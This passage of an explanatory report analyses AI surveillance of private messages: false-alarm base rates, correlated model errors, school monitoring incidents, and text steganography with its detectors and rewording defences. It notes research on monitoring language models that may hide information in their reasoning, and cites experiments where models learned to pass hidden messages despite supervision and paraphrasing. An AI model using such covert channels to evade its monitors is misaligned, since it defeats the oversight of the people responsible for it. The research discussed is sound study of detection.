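A monitoring system can flag a harmless message, which is a *false alarm*, or fail to flag a relevant one, which is a *missed message*. How much trouble false alarms cause depends mostly on the *base rate*, the share of all messages that are the kind the agency is looking for. For something as rare as a planned attack, nearly every message a detector flags will be a false alarm, even if the detector sounds excellent.

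### The base-rate problem

In the country from the cost estimate, people send 500 million messages a day. If 50 of those messages concern a planned attack, and the agency's detector catches 99 percent of relevant messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, it will flag about 50 relevant messages and about 500,000 harmless ones. An officer who opens a flagged message at random has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a relevant one.

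The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of relevant messages that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless messages that it flags. In the example, *b* is one in ten million. Raising *c* from 99 to 100 percent would hardly matter, because the detector would catch only half a message more per day. The share of flags that are right depends mainly on how *f* compares with *b*. For half of them to be right, the detector could make only about one false alarm per ten million harmless messages, a rate 10,000 times lower than in the example.

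Checking 500,000 flags at ten minutes each takes about 83,000 hours. Doing this every day would require about 10,400 staff, even if they worked eight hours a day with no days off. At the $100,000 salary assumed earlier, they would cost about $1 billion a year, compared with $14 million for the models.

An agency can reduce false alarms by requiring more signs before it flags anything, such as a weapon, a date and a place together. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calculates that as the required number of matching signs rises, false alarms fall very quickly while the system still catches most real targets. But once the system requires more signs than a real target usually shows, it starts to lose the targets too. It would presumably miss careful plotters first, since they give away the least.

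### Why a second check helps less than expected

Suppose a second detector with the same error rates reads every message the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it will wrongly flag one in a thousand of the 500,000 false alarms, leaving about 500. It will also flag 49 of the relevant messages. About one in eleven of the remaining flags will then be correct, and a dozen officers could check them all.

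But a message that the first detector wrongly flagged is probably hard to classify, so the second is more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Statisticians measure this with a *correlation*, which is 0 if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make them together. With a correlation of just 0.01, about 5,500 false flags would remain after the second check, and with a correlation of 0.1, about 50,000 would.

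Different language models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from flagging messages, so the 0.77 figure doesn't carry over directly, but it is far from the zero correlation expected if the models' errors were independent.

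Using different companies' models doesn't solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text.

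Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For nearly every question, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example closer to surveillance. Ten models searched a simulated company's records for employees who posed a threat to it. One of the culprits, Jax, tricked a colleague named Chris over the phone and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still listed Chris as a suspect. The other two noticed that the login came from an unfamiliar device while Chris was working normally on the usual one. An agency that ran any two of the eight models that listed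 Chris might have taken the second result as confirmation of the first.

A second check is more useful when it uses different evidence, such as metadata or earlier months of the conversation, than when it runs the same ten messages through another model.

### How models misread private chat

Jokes and exaggeration cause many false alarms. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested three models on YouTube comments and found that the models wrongly flagged sarcasm, informal phrasing and emotional language. GPT often flagged comments that described a breakdown or encouraged someone's recovery. Fiction also causes false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) describes a user who was acting out a horror story with a companion chatbot and wrote of being dragged away screaming. Some models classed the conversation as physical aggression.

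*Quotation* is difficult because someone who repeats a threat in order to report it uses the same words as the person who made it. It can also lead to missed messages. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The service caught 95 percent of invented messages from perpetrators but only 64 percent of those in which a third person reported harm that was still going on. (The service has settings for such reports, which the test did not use.)

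A model that reads ordinary prose well can miss the meaning of a message written in slang. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied posts from a forum for incels, an online subculture of men who resent women. There, "roping" means suicide, but Llama 3.3 defined it as starting a romantic relationship. "Going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger, but Llama defined it as being very upset. Without help, Llama correctly defined only 45 percent of such terms, but with ten example posts for each term it got 90 percent right. An agency with a large archive could supply such examples if it already knew which words to look up.

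In *dialect and in-group speech*, a word's meaning depends on who uses it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight older models 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups also use among themselves, often affectionately. The models' agreement with readers from those communities was close to that of random guessing, and it was lowest for a word that Black Americans have reclaimed. One model flagged every friendly use as harmful. Explaining the distinction in the instructions helped some models and made others worse.

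*Little-studied languages* can add to all these problems. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 missed more than 40 percent of abusive comments. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dark humour and found a notable gap between their results in English and in Arabic, though Arabic is not a little-studied language. Tuzhykov's service caught harmful messages at least as well in Ukrainian as in English, so a smaller language does not always lead to more missed messages.

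*Missing context* is the hardest cause to fix, because the information that explains a message may be in a phone call or a photograph. In the Balkan test, adding context raised the share of abusive comments GPT-3.5 caught from 65 to 79 percent, but it also raised the share of harmless comments it flagged from 15 to 21 percent.

### Measured error rates

There is little direct evidence on how well models detect threats in private messages. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found only a few earlier studies of life-threatening language. Most measurements come from related tasks. For example, *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) hid four threats among many harmless records.

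| Test | Relevant items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tuzhykov: screening service, invented English messages | 89% | 1.3% |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach*: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4 of 4 | 10% |
| The same test: GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 44.5% |
| Flynt: ten models, simulated company | 2 of 2 | 2% to 81% of innocent employees |
| Ren and colleagues: 20 models, chats with a companion chatbot | No single figure | 3% to 90% |
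| Balkan comments: GPT-4.1 | 58% | About 4% |

The lowest false alarm rate in the last column is 13 times the 0.1 percent in the worked example. That comparison is harsh, because most harmless messages in real traffic are far easier to classify than the ones in these tests. Tuzhykov wrote harmless messages that resembled harmful ones, and Ren and colleagues chose conversations that several models had already flagged. Some of the models are also old, but newer models don't always raise fewer false alarms. In Ren and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 flagged 26 percent of the harmless chats and the older GPT-4o flagged 25 percent, while a tiny Qwen model flagged 3 percent.

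As in the example, the share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate. If one message in a hundred were harmful, about 40 percent of the screening service's flags on English messages would be right. If one in ten million were harmful, about one flag in 150,000 would be right. Tuzhykov's more cautious estimates for the one-in-a-hundred case, which allow for the small samples, range from 8 to 20 percent depending on the type of harm.

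None of the tests is large enough to show that a detector is accurate enough to use on a whole country's messages. Tuzhykov's service flagged none of 99 unrelated everyday messages, but a detector that wrongly flags 3 percent of such messages would pass that test about one time in twenty. Ruling out a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, and ruling out a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million. Someone would also have to confirm that all 30 million were harmless.

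### What happened in American schools

The best evidence from everyday use comes from public schools in the United States. Thousands of districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, bullying and violence. Staff can alert the police. The software uses machine learning but not necessarily a language model, so its error rates are only a rough guide to a language model's, and how people responded to its flags is more informative.

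*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes records that the Associated Press obtained from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Gaggle software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

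Being right a third of the time is far better than being right once in 10,000 times. One reason for the difference is that unhappy teenagers are much more common than terrorists. Another is that people review the flags before schools see them. Gaggle says that trained staff remove the false alarms, though the AI Incident Database notes that a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges the company outsources this work to contractors. The software may therefore have flagged many more harmless messages than schools saw. Nobody counted the pupils in trouble whom the software missed.

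Some pupils faced severe consequences after software flagged their messages. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. Her family says officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The software had correctly found the sentence, and the adults who read it could have looked at the teasing before it, but a state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the incident as a teachable moment.

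In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state mental-health law. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said many children remember such examinations as traumatic. The hospitalisations may also have kept some of these children alive.

There is a real case for the software, which Lawrence officials say detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If they are right, many parents would accept several hundred false alarms, especially where the usual result is a short talk with a counsellor. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that about 10 percent of pupils in the Vancouver, Washington, district triggered an alert within a year. One girl had to see the principal over a mildly violent short story. But a counsellor there said even a false alarm gave her a chance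 to get to know a pupil she hadn't met.

Students often had trouble contesting a flag. Gaggle labelled photographs by a Lawrence class as nudity and deleted them from the school accounts, and the EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes an account that even administrators could not see what the software had flagged. Some students had backups, which showed that the flags were wrong. Collecting the evidence also put students' privacy at risk. According to Newsday, reporters investigating the software were accidentally given access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with the link could have read.

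The companies keep their false-alarm rates to themselves, so outsiders depend on records requests like the one in Lawrence. The district there has since changed to a similar product, and a jury is due to hear the students' lawsuit in January 2027, as Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, reports. (The European dispute over scanning for child abuse, covered in a later section, also involves contested error figures.)

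### Officers who trust the machine too much

The usual safeguard against false alarms is to have a person check every flag before anyone acts on it, which works only if that person is willing to reject a flag. In Baltimore County, Maryland, police drew guns on four teenagers outside their school after an AI camera system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon. In their lawsuit, the students allege that the district had no protocols to guard against false alerts, according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026).

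Unlike a camera, a language model can give an officer an argument to support its warning. Stanley warned that reviewers may take a model's warnings more seriously because its judgement is sophisticated. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* makes a similar point about intelligence analysts, citing research on *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. Models write in the same confident tone whether the evidence is strong or weak. They may also give a different answer when run again on the same message. Tuzhykov's service changed its decision on 3.2 percent of messages across three identical runs, but an officer who sees only one answer can't tell which messages those are.

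Too many false alarms could also cause the opposite mistake, dismissing a correct flag. An officer whose last 2,000 flags were all harmless may close the next one after a glance, even if it is correct. Agencies could test for both problems by slipping messages with known answers into the queue, and they could show officers the conversation before the model's explanation. Both measures would use some of the time the software is supposed to save.

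### Why nobody can properly test predictions about people

Finding out whether a flag was right is much harder for predictions than for questions of fact, such as whether a message mentions a gun. Just Security gives the example of a model that flags someone as a potential attacker. If no attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's mind. If someone the model didn't flag does attack, the model may have missed a clue, or there may have been no clue to find.

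Acting on a flag makes it even harder to tell whether the flag was right. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and deleted it. The software caught it, and staff took them away about five minutes later. If nothing happened to the teacher afterwards, that would fit either a prevented attack or a bad joke, so a vendor can count every such case as a success and a critic can count it as a false alarm.

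Researchers would normally settle such a question with an experiment in which officers act on a random half of the flags and ignore the rest, but no school would ignore half of its suicide warnings. An agency could instead run a model on old messages and compare its predictions with what people later did, provided nobody had acted on the flags at the time. This would be a fair test for common events such as strikes. Terrorist attacks would provide very few cases to learn from, and the people planning the next one might write quite differently from earlier attackers.

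The remaining option is to ask experienced officers whether they agree with the model. Their agreement wouldn't show that the model is accurate, because they may share its biases. Some labels, such as "politically unreliable", can't be checked against any fact, because the government decides who counts as unreliable.

### Evidence and intimidation

Police who need evidence have a strong reason to care about these errors, because they have to persuade a prosecutor and then a court. Every false lead also takes officers' time away from real leads. Half a million flags a day would be useless to them. They would probably have to raise the threshold for flagging a message or search only the messages of people they already suspected, which would bring them back towards targeted surveillance.

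A government that wants to frighten people has less need to check whether the model's alarms are right. If it can detain someone without a trial, nobody has to prove that the model was right, and arresting a harmless person may scare the neighbours just as much. The Israeli commander who reportedly wanted 100 arrests a month needed a long enough list of names more than an accurate one. False alarms could even be useful to such a government. In the example country, 500,000 false alarms a day comes to about seven a year for every phone, so officials who wanted an excuse to arrest someone would often find one on file.

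Such a government may also be looking for something much more common than a planned attack. Suppose that one message in a hundred criticises the president, and that the detector has the same error rates as before. It would now flag about 4.95 million critical messages a day and 495,000 harmless ones, so 91 percent of its flags would be right. Mass reading is therefore a good way to find critics, even though it is a poor way to find terrorists, whose messages are much rarer. Private criticism is probably harder to recognise than these error rates imply, but even with ten times as many false alarms, half of the flags would be right.

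Errors still harm such a government. If it punishes people more or less at random, they gain little by keeping quiet, and wrongful arrests can turn loyal families against it. It also needs to find real plots, and fifty messages about a coup would be as hard to find among 500 million as fifty about a bombing.

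## Detecting hidden messages in ordinary-looking text

People planning a coup or a bombing can also put a *hidden message* inside ordinary-looking text, so that an officer who opens the right text sees nothing wrong with it. Researchers call this steganography, and they call its detection steganalysis. End-to-end encryption doesn't provide the same disguise, because anyone watching can still see that two people are in touch, and using it can itself attract attention, as in Mali.

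A monitor can find a hidden message only if texts that carry one differ in some way from texts that don't. If the sender and recipient have agreed on a code word, the text itself may contain no such difference. Software that hides a message in many small choices of wording usually leaves a statistical trace, though it can be too faint to use.

### Agreed code words

Suppose two smugglers agree that "Grandma is out of hospital" means a shipment has crossed the border. Many people send a sentence like that every day, and the smuggler who sends it needs no special software. A language model can't work out the second meaning from the sentence, because only the smugglers know it.

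An officer therefore needs outside knowledge. An informant may explain the code, or police may find a list of phrases on a seized phone. Sometimes the message conflicts with the facts, for example if it mentions seeing Grandma but both of the sender's grandmothers died years ago. A language model with access to official records could look for such conflicts across many messages, much as the model in Mira's case used a tram map and a list of roadworks. It would also wrongly flag some innocent messages, such as those from people who call an elderly neighbour Grandma.

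Repetition can also reveal a code. For example, a phrase might appear six times in a year, each time the day before a van that the police are watching crosses the border. If the van crosses on one day in ten, the chance of six coincidences in a row is one in a million. But a system that compares a million phrases with the van's movements would find about one match this good by luck. The match is much stronger evidence if an informant had already mentioned the phrase.

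Slang is easier for a model to learn than a private code, because many people use it in their posts. A code that two people use once leaves no such examples, but it can express only what they planned in advance. They could use "The match begins tomorrow" to announce a date, but not to explain that the police have closed the bridge and everyone should take the back road.

### The prisoners' problem

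At many points in a sentence, several words would fit, and two people who share a secret key can hide a message in which ones they choose. Language models suit this well because they compute the probability of every possible next word, so software can choose words that encode the message and still produce fluent text.

The standard way to think about detection comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other. If the warden notices anything suspicious, he stops the letters and puts both prisoners in solitary confinement. They therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

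According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then secret. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. A sensor might be allowed to report how many missiles there were but not where they were, so each country had to make sure the other's equipment wasn't secretly transmitting the locations.

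Researchers normally assume that the warden knows which hiding method the prisoners use and lacks only their key. This is sensible because methods leak and a captured phone may contain the software. Researchers also distinguish a passive warden, who only reads the letters, from an active one, who changes them. Most of the surveillance described so far is passive.

### Cachin's definition of security

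*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) turned the warden's problem into a statistical one. The warden has to decide whether Alice wrote a letter normally or hid something in it. Each possibility makes some letters more likely than others, so the warden has reason for suspicion if the letter would be rare in normal writing but common in writing that hides a message.

How well the warden can do depends on how far apart the two sets of odds are. Cachin measures this with *relative entropy*, a kind of statistical distance whose value depends on the direction in which one measures it. Measured from altered text to normal text, it is:

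distance = sum, over all possible words, of a × log₂(a ÷ n)

Here *n* is a word's normal odds and *a* is its odds when the writer is hiding something. The logarithm counts doublings, so a word that becomes twice as likely scores 1 bit and one that becomes half as likely scores −1 bit.

In a toy language, a writer always has the same three words to choose from:

| Word | Normal odds | Odds with hiding | Contribution to the distance |
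|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.132 |
| Less common | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.066 |
| Rarest | 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.330 |

The contributions add up to a distance of about 0.13 bits per word. No single word proves anything, because normal writers use even the rarest word, but the evidence accumulates. According to Stein's lemma, for a fixed share of missed messages, the lowest false-alarm rate that any test can reach roughly halves with each bit of distance, which here means every seven or eight words. Twenty halvings bring the rate down to about one in a million, so the monitor needs about 150 words to reach it.

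In this example, the best test is to count the rarest word. It should appear about 15 times in 150 words of normal text and 37 or 38 times in altered text. If the monitor flags any text with 36 or more, it will flag fewer than one normal text in a million and catch nearly two-thirds of the altered ones. With 300 words, it could catch about 99 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

(Cachin's own definition measures the distance from normal text to altered text, which here is 0.105 bits. That figure determines how quickly missed messages become rarer when the monitor fixes the false-alarm rate instead.)

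This sounds very promising for an agency. The 500 million messages a day in the earlier example contain about 10 billion words, or 67 million stretches of 150 words. At a rate of one per million stretches, officers would have only 67 false alarms a day to check.

### Knowing what is normal

The calculation works only if the monitor knows the normal odds exactly. Suppose an innocent person uses the rarest word 20 percent of the time instead of 10. The 150-word test will flag about one in eight of this person's texts, when it should flag fewer than one in a million. The 300-word test will flag most of them. Longer texts make the problem worse because they provide stronger evidence that the writer differs from the assumed norm, and the monitor mistakes that difference for a hidden message.

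Real writing uses far more than three words, and their odds depend on the writer, the reader, the subject and the day. Cachin accounts for outside events that change what people write about, such as news or local weather, by assuming that everybody knows about them. A prison warden could perhaps learn two prisoners' writing habits, but an agency reading a whole country's messages would have to estimate those of millions of people, some of whom write very little.

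Researchers who study AI systems have the same difficulty. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out that the classical methods need a known sample of innocent text for comparison. They consider it infeasible to get one for a language model that may be hiding information in its written reasoning.

Smaller changes also take more text to detect. If hiding a message raised the probability of the rarest word only to 0.175, taking the difference evenly from the other two words, the distance would fall to about 0.04 bits and the monitor would need around 500 words. A monitor who must never accuse an innocent person couldn't flag anything in the toy language, because even a normal writer might use the rarest word a hundred times in a row by chance.

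If hiding a message doesn't change the odds of any text appearing, the distance is zero, and no test can do better than guessing, even with more text, a better language model or a bigger computer. Cachin calls such a method perfectly secure.

### What "provably secure" assumes

Researchers have published several methods of hiding messages in text with mathematical proofs of perfect security, meaning that examining a text doesn't change the odds that it contains a hidden message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, August 2026) compares six methods that it classes as provably secure, four of which meet this standard. Another common kind of proof gives a slightly weaker guarantee, that no program with a realistic amount of computing power could detect hidden messages noticeably better than by guessing.

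These proofs treat the language model's own output as normal text, so they show that nobody can tell a text with a hidden message from any other text the same model might have generated. They don't show whether the text resembles something Alice would have written.

Cachin gives an extreme example of the same gap. Where people normally send each other perfectly random bits, hiding an encrypted message in those bits counts as perfectly secure because it leaves no statistical trace, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

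In *Passing Covert Messages on Public Platforms*, Bauer, Howes and colleagues (2021) consider the usual security measurements inadequate because they show how far hiding a message moves a text from the model's normal output, but not whether someone could pick that text out from real people's posts. Yan and colleagues list this problem among the field's open challenges and note that most studies still don't ask human readers or a language model to judge the texts.

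*Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector on several methods, including Discop, one of the four that leave the model's odds unchanged. The detector had not been trained on any Discop texts, yet it classified 85 percent of the texts correctly. The researchers had produced the hidden messages with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and used film reviews by real people as the normal text. This result doesn't contradict the proof, because Discop's texts should look exactly like GPT-2's other output, so the detector must mostly have been distinguishing GPT-2's writing from people's.

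A proof also doesn't cover mistakes outside the mathematics. Yan and colleagues observe that in current experiments, the software usually stops writing as soon as it has hidden the whole message, which can leave the visible text unfinished. Police may also find the hiding program on a seized phone, in which case they don't need to analyze the text statistically.

### People who suddenly write like a machine

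Suppose a man has spent years sending his cousin messages like "k there in 10", then starts sending her neat 200-word paragraphs about growing tomatoes, and she replies in the same style. An agency that has stored his earlier messages could easily notice the change. It could become interested in him without finding anything hidden in the paragraphs.

There are many innocent explanations. His new phone may offer to rewrite his messages, he may be writing in a language he is still learning, or he may have let an assistant answer for him, as the ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages can. The cousin's sudden change of style is harder to explain innocently, though people do copy each other's habits.

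Recognising machine-written text helps an agency find hidden messages only while such text is unusual. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million hide messages in machine-written text, and an agency can recognise such text perfectly. If 1,000 other people also send machine-written messages, about one in 11 of the people the agency flags is hiding something. If 300,000 others do, the figure falls to about one in 3,000, which makes the people hiding messages much safer even though their method has not improved.

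In Cachin's terms, normal text is moving closer to what the proofs assume. It will probably never match exactly, because people use different models, give them different instructions and edit the results. They may also keep typing short messages like "k there in 10" by hand, since asking a model for help would take longer. A change in one person's habits can still be suspicious even when machine-written text is common.

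### How detectors work

Yan and colleagues reviewed 148 ways of hiding messages in text and 60 detectors. Only five of the detectors are suited to large language models. Most of the newer hiding methods can work with any model that supplies word probabilities, so people can switch to a better model as soon as one appears. Most detectors are built around older, smaller networks, and their designers would have to rework them.

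The detectors report only whether a text contains a hidden message. They don't recover the message, which would normally require the key. This makes a false alarm unusually hard to correct. An officer can read a message flagged as a bomb threat and see that it is a joke. But reading a flagged paragraph about tomatoes doesn't show whether it hides a message, and the person who wrote it can't easily prove that it doesn't.

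Older detectors learn from thousands of labelled examples which combinations of words tend to appear in texts with hidden messages. Others measure more directly how likely the words are. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) ran each text through two small language models and recorded how likely each token was in context. If software had to pick unlikely words to spell out a message, the likelihood drops on average or varies more from token to token. Their detector also checked whether an answer fitted its question. This check added little, and someone monitoring private chat usually wouldn't have a question to compare with.

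A language model can also serve as the detector. *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (2024) describes two methods. The model can generate a written answer about whether a text contains a hidden message, or a small extra program can convert the numbers the model computes while processing the text into a probability that it does.

Asking a chatbot whether a text hides a message works badly. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT was given 32 labelled examples and was right 49 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the type of text and the hiding method. Half the texts carried a message, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Llama did no better than guessing at first, but after further training on thousands of examples it reached 78 to 91 percent, compared with 61 to 82 percent for the older detectors. The researchers later trained a general version in nine hours on a single consumer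 graphics card, so an agency wouldn't need much money to do the same.

Llama did better partly because it detected sentences that made no sense, as a person would. GPT-2 wrote many of these, but current models write far fewer, so a detector that relies on nonsense will probably do worse against them.

Some methods leave the words alone and hide information in invisible characters or unusual spacing. Software can find these easily, and Dimgba and Williams' scanner caught all 104 of the texts in its main test that used invisible characters. A scanner for a whole country would need exceptions, because ordinary Persian spelling uses one of the same characters. (Governments have used such tricks themselves. Anderson and Petitcolas relate that in the 1980s Margaret Thatcher apparently had word processors programmed to encode their identity in the spacing of words, so that leaked cabinet documents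 could be traced to disloyal ministers.)

### Length, hiding rate and unfamiliar text

Detectors do better with longer texts, as one would expect from Stein's lemma. Bai and colleagues found that their models correctly classified fewer than 80 percent of sentences with under 10 tokens, about 90 percent of those with more than 20, and all of those with more than 70. In one set of short tweets, the detector missed a message hidden in "Bit worried my poor pup" and raised a false alarm over "Yay", which is probably too short for any detector to classify reliably.

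Detection also depends on how much a sender hides in each text. Dimgba and Williams compared dense hiding, which put one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) in every token, with a sparse method that replaced a few words with synonyms. Given one text with a hidden message and one without, their detector would score the first higher 99 percent of the time for dense hiding and 73 percent for synonyms. Guessing would give 50 percent. The texts without hidden messages were ordinary writing from the same models, so the detector couldn't get these results just by recognising machine-made text.

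But the synonyms carried only one to four bits in each text. "See everyone in the square at six" has 33 characters including spaces, or 165 bits at five bits per character. Dense hiding could fit that into about 110 words. Synonyms would need more than forty texts, and a monitor who suspected the right person could examine all of them together.

Detection accuracy also depends heavily on the hiding method. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) reports that a detector was right 95.5 percent of the time against one method and 74.5 percent against a newer one. Here too the normal texts came from the same model as the texts with hidden messages, which makes the test fairer than a comparison with human writing. An agency can't choose which method its targets use, so a detector's best score is a poor guide to how well it would work in practice.

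Scores often fall when the text is unlike what the detector learned from. Bai and colleagues trained their general detector on film reviews and tweets, then tried it on several kinds of text:

| Text | Used in training? | Classified correctly | Normal texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yes | 85–94% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews from another collection | No | 94–98% | 3.3% |
| News | No | 77–82% | 12.4% |
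| Tweets | Yes | 78–80% | 21.7% |
| A collection called Commonsense | No | 73–77% | 22.5% |

The detector worked well on new film reviews, which resemble the old ones, and much less well on news. It had trouble with tweets even though it was trained on them, probably because they are short and their grammar is loose. Of the texts in the table, tweets are the most like private chat. Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 3.3 percent, would produce 16.5 million false alarms a day in the example country.

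No detector has a published score on a large collection of real private messages. According to Yan and colleagues, 46 of the 60 detectors were tested on tweets from 2009, 43 on film reviews from 2011 and 31 on American news from 2017, with many tested on more than one of these collections. Using the same collections makes detectors easier to compare, but these date from before people wrote with chatbots, so a detector trained on them has learned an outdated picture of normal writing.

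Bauer and colleagues tested how detection might work on a public platform, where hardly anyone hides messages. They built their strongest detector from one designed to recognise GPT-2's writing, using exact knowledge of how they had adapted the model. It still produced too many false alarms to be useful when hidden messages made up 0.1 percent of posts or less. Looking at whole accounts instead of single posts didn't solve this if fewer than 1 percent of users hid messages and those users often posted normally too.

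A detector is therefore more useful for checking a few people whom an agency already suspects than for scanning everyone's messages. It wrongly flags fewer innocent texts because it checks fewer of them, and it can compare each person's messages with their earlier writing.

An agency that stores messages can also wait for better detectors, and could check texts from 2026 with tools built in 2036. If hiding a message left any difference from the writer's normal text, a better model of that writer may reveal it later, when the sender can no longer do anything about it. Anderson and Petitcolas warned that a warden may have access to future technology, although they were thinking mainly of people removing copyright marks from old recordings.

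### Rewording everything

An active warden can stop a hidden message without detecting it. If the message depends on the exact choice of words, changing the words will usually destroy it. Postal censors did this by hand in the twentieth century. Anderson and Petitcolas describe how censors deleted the X's that lovers put in letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments, in case the positions meant something. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden meaning.

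The censor unexpectedly learned from the reply that the exact word mattered. An agency could do the same to a suspect by rewording one message and waiting to see whether the recipient asks about it. But innocent recipients might also ask if the new wording sounded odd.

A language model can do such rewording automatically. Dimgba and Williams tested this on answers written by two AI models, with 104 examples of each kind. They compared rewording everything with rewording only what their detector flagged, at a sensitive setting and at a strict one meant to limit false alarms:

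| | Reword everything | Reword flagged texts, sensitive setting | Reword flagged texts, strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely hidden messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Messages hidden in synonyms stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Normal texts reworded | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewording a text almost always stopped its hidden message. With the strict setting, however, the detector let all but one of the messages hidden in synonyms through unchanged. The sensitive setting stopped many more, but it also reworded a third of the normal texts. An agency that wanted to stop hidden messages reliably would therefore have to reword nearly everyone's messages.

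"Stopped" means that the recipient's software could no longer recover the complete message, so part of it might have survived. The senders also had a limited choice of methods. When Dimgba and Williams let a simulated sender switch between dense hiding and synonyms after each failure, 12 of 48 messages got through the sensitive system in the last round, compared with 6 for a sender who never switched. That difference could be due to chance. Making the rewording less predictable did not clearly help.

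Other hiding methods are built to survive changes to the text. *STEAD* (2026) reports that replacing one word in ten makes most methods almost useless, but not the one it proposes. Dimgba and Williams also cite experiments in which language models learned to pass hidden messages to each other despite supervision and paraphrasing. If a state started rewording messages, people would have a reason to use such methods.

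The computing would be cheap. With the token counts and September 2026 prices used earlier for triage, GPT-6 Luna could read and rewrite all 500 million messages in the example country for about $15,000 a day, or $5.5 million a year. Half of that would pay for reading the messages, which an agency might be doing anyway.

The greater harm would be to the people whose messages were changed. A paraphrase can lose a joke or soften an apology, and it can seriously distort a doctor's instructions or the terms of a sale. Dimgba and Williams measured how closely the reworded normal texts matched the originals, using a score on which 1 means no change. The average was about 0.96 and the lowest about 0.90. But the same model did the rewording and computed the score, and nobody checked whether the facts had changed. In a country where people send 500 million messages a day, even one serious mistake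 in 100,000 messages would mean 5,000 mistakes a day.

Rewording messages would also be impossible to keep secret, because two friends who compared phones would see that the message sent differed from the one received. Prosecutors would lose evidence too, since a defendant could say that the language model wrote the incriminating words.

The state would also have to control the route messages take, because a cable tap that only copies traffic can't change them. A phone company could alter ordinary texts, and a messaging company could alter chats it can read. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because the recipient's app would reject a message altered on the way.

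Rewording a message does little against a code that depends on meaning. It might change "The match begins tomorrow" to "The game starts tomorrow", but the recipient would still know what to do.

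## Scanning inside messaging services: the European dispute

Encryption can stop a state from reading or altering a message in transit, but the sender's phone holds the message in plain text. For more than four years, the European Union has argued over whether messaging companies should check private messages for child sexual abuse, either on users' phones or on the companies' own servers, and report what they find. Opponents call the proposed law "Chat Control". In most versions, the companies' software would also check the messages of people who are not suspected of anything.

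### Known images, new images and grooming

Companies find *known images* by comparing pictures with a database of confirmed abuse material. Software turns each picture into a *hash*, a short code that changes little when somebody resizes the picture. A simple version shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for the rest. A smaller copy of the same photo might differ in two or three of the 64 digits, and an unrelated photo in about half. Comparing hashes doesn't require interpreting what a picture shows, but it can find only pictures that are already in the database.

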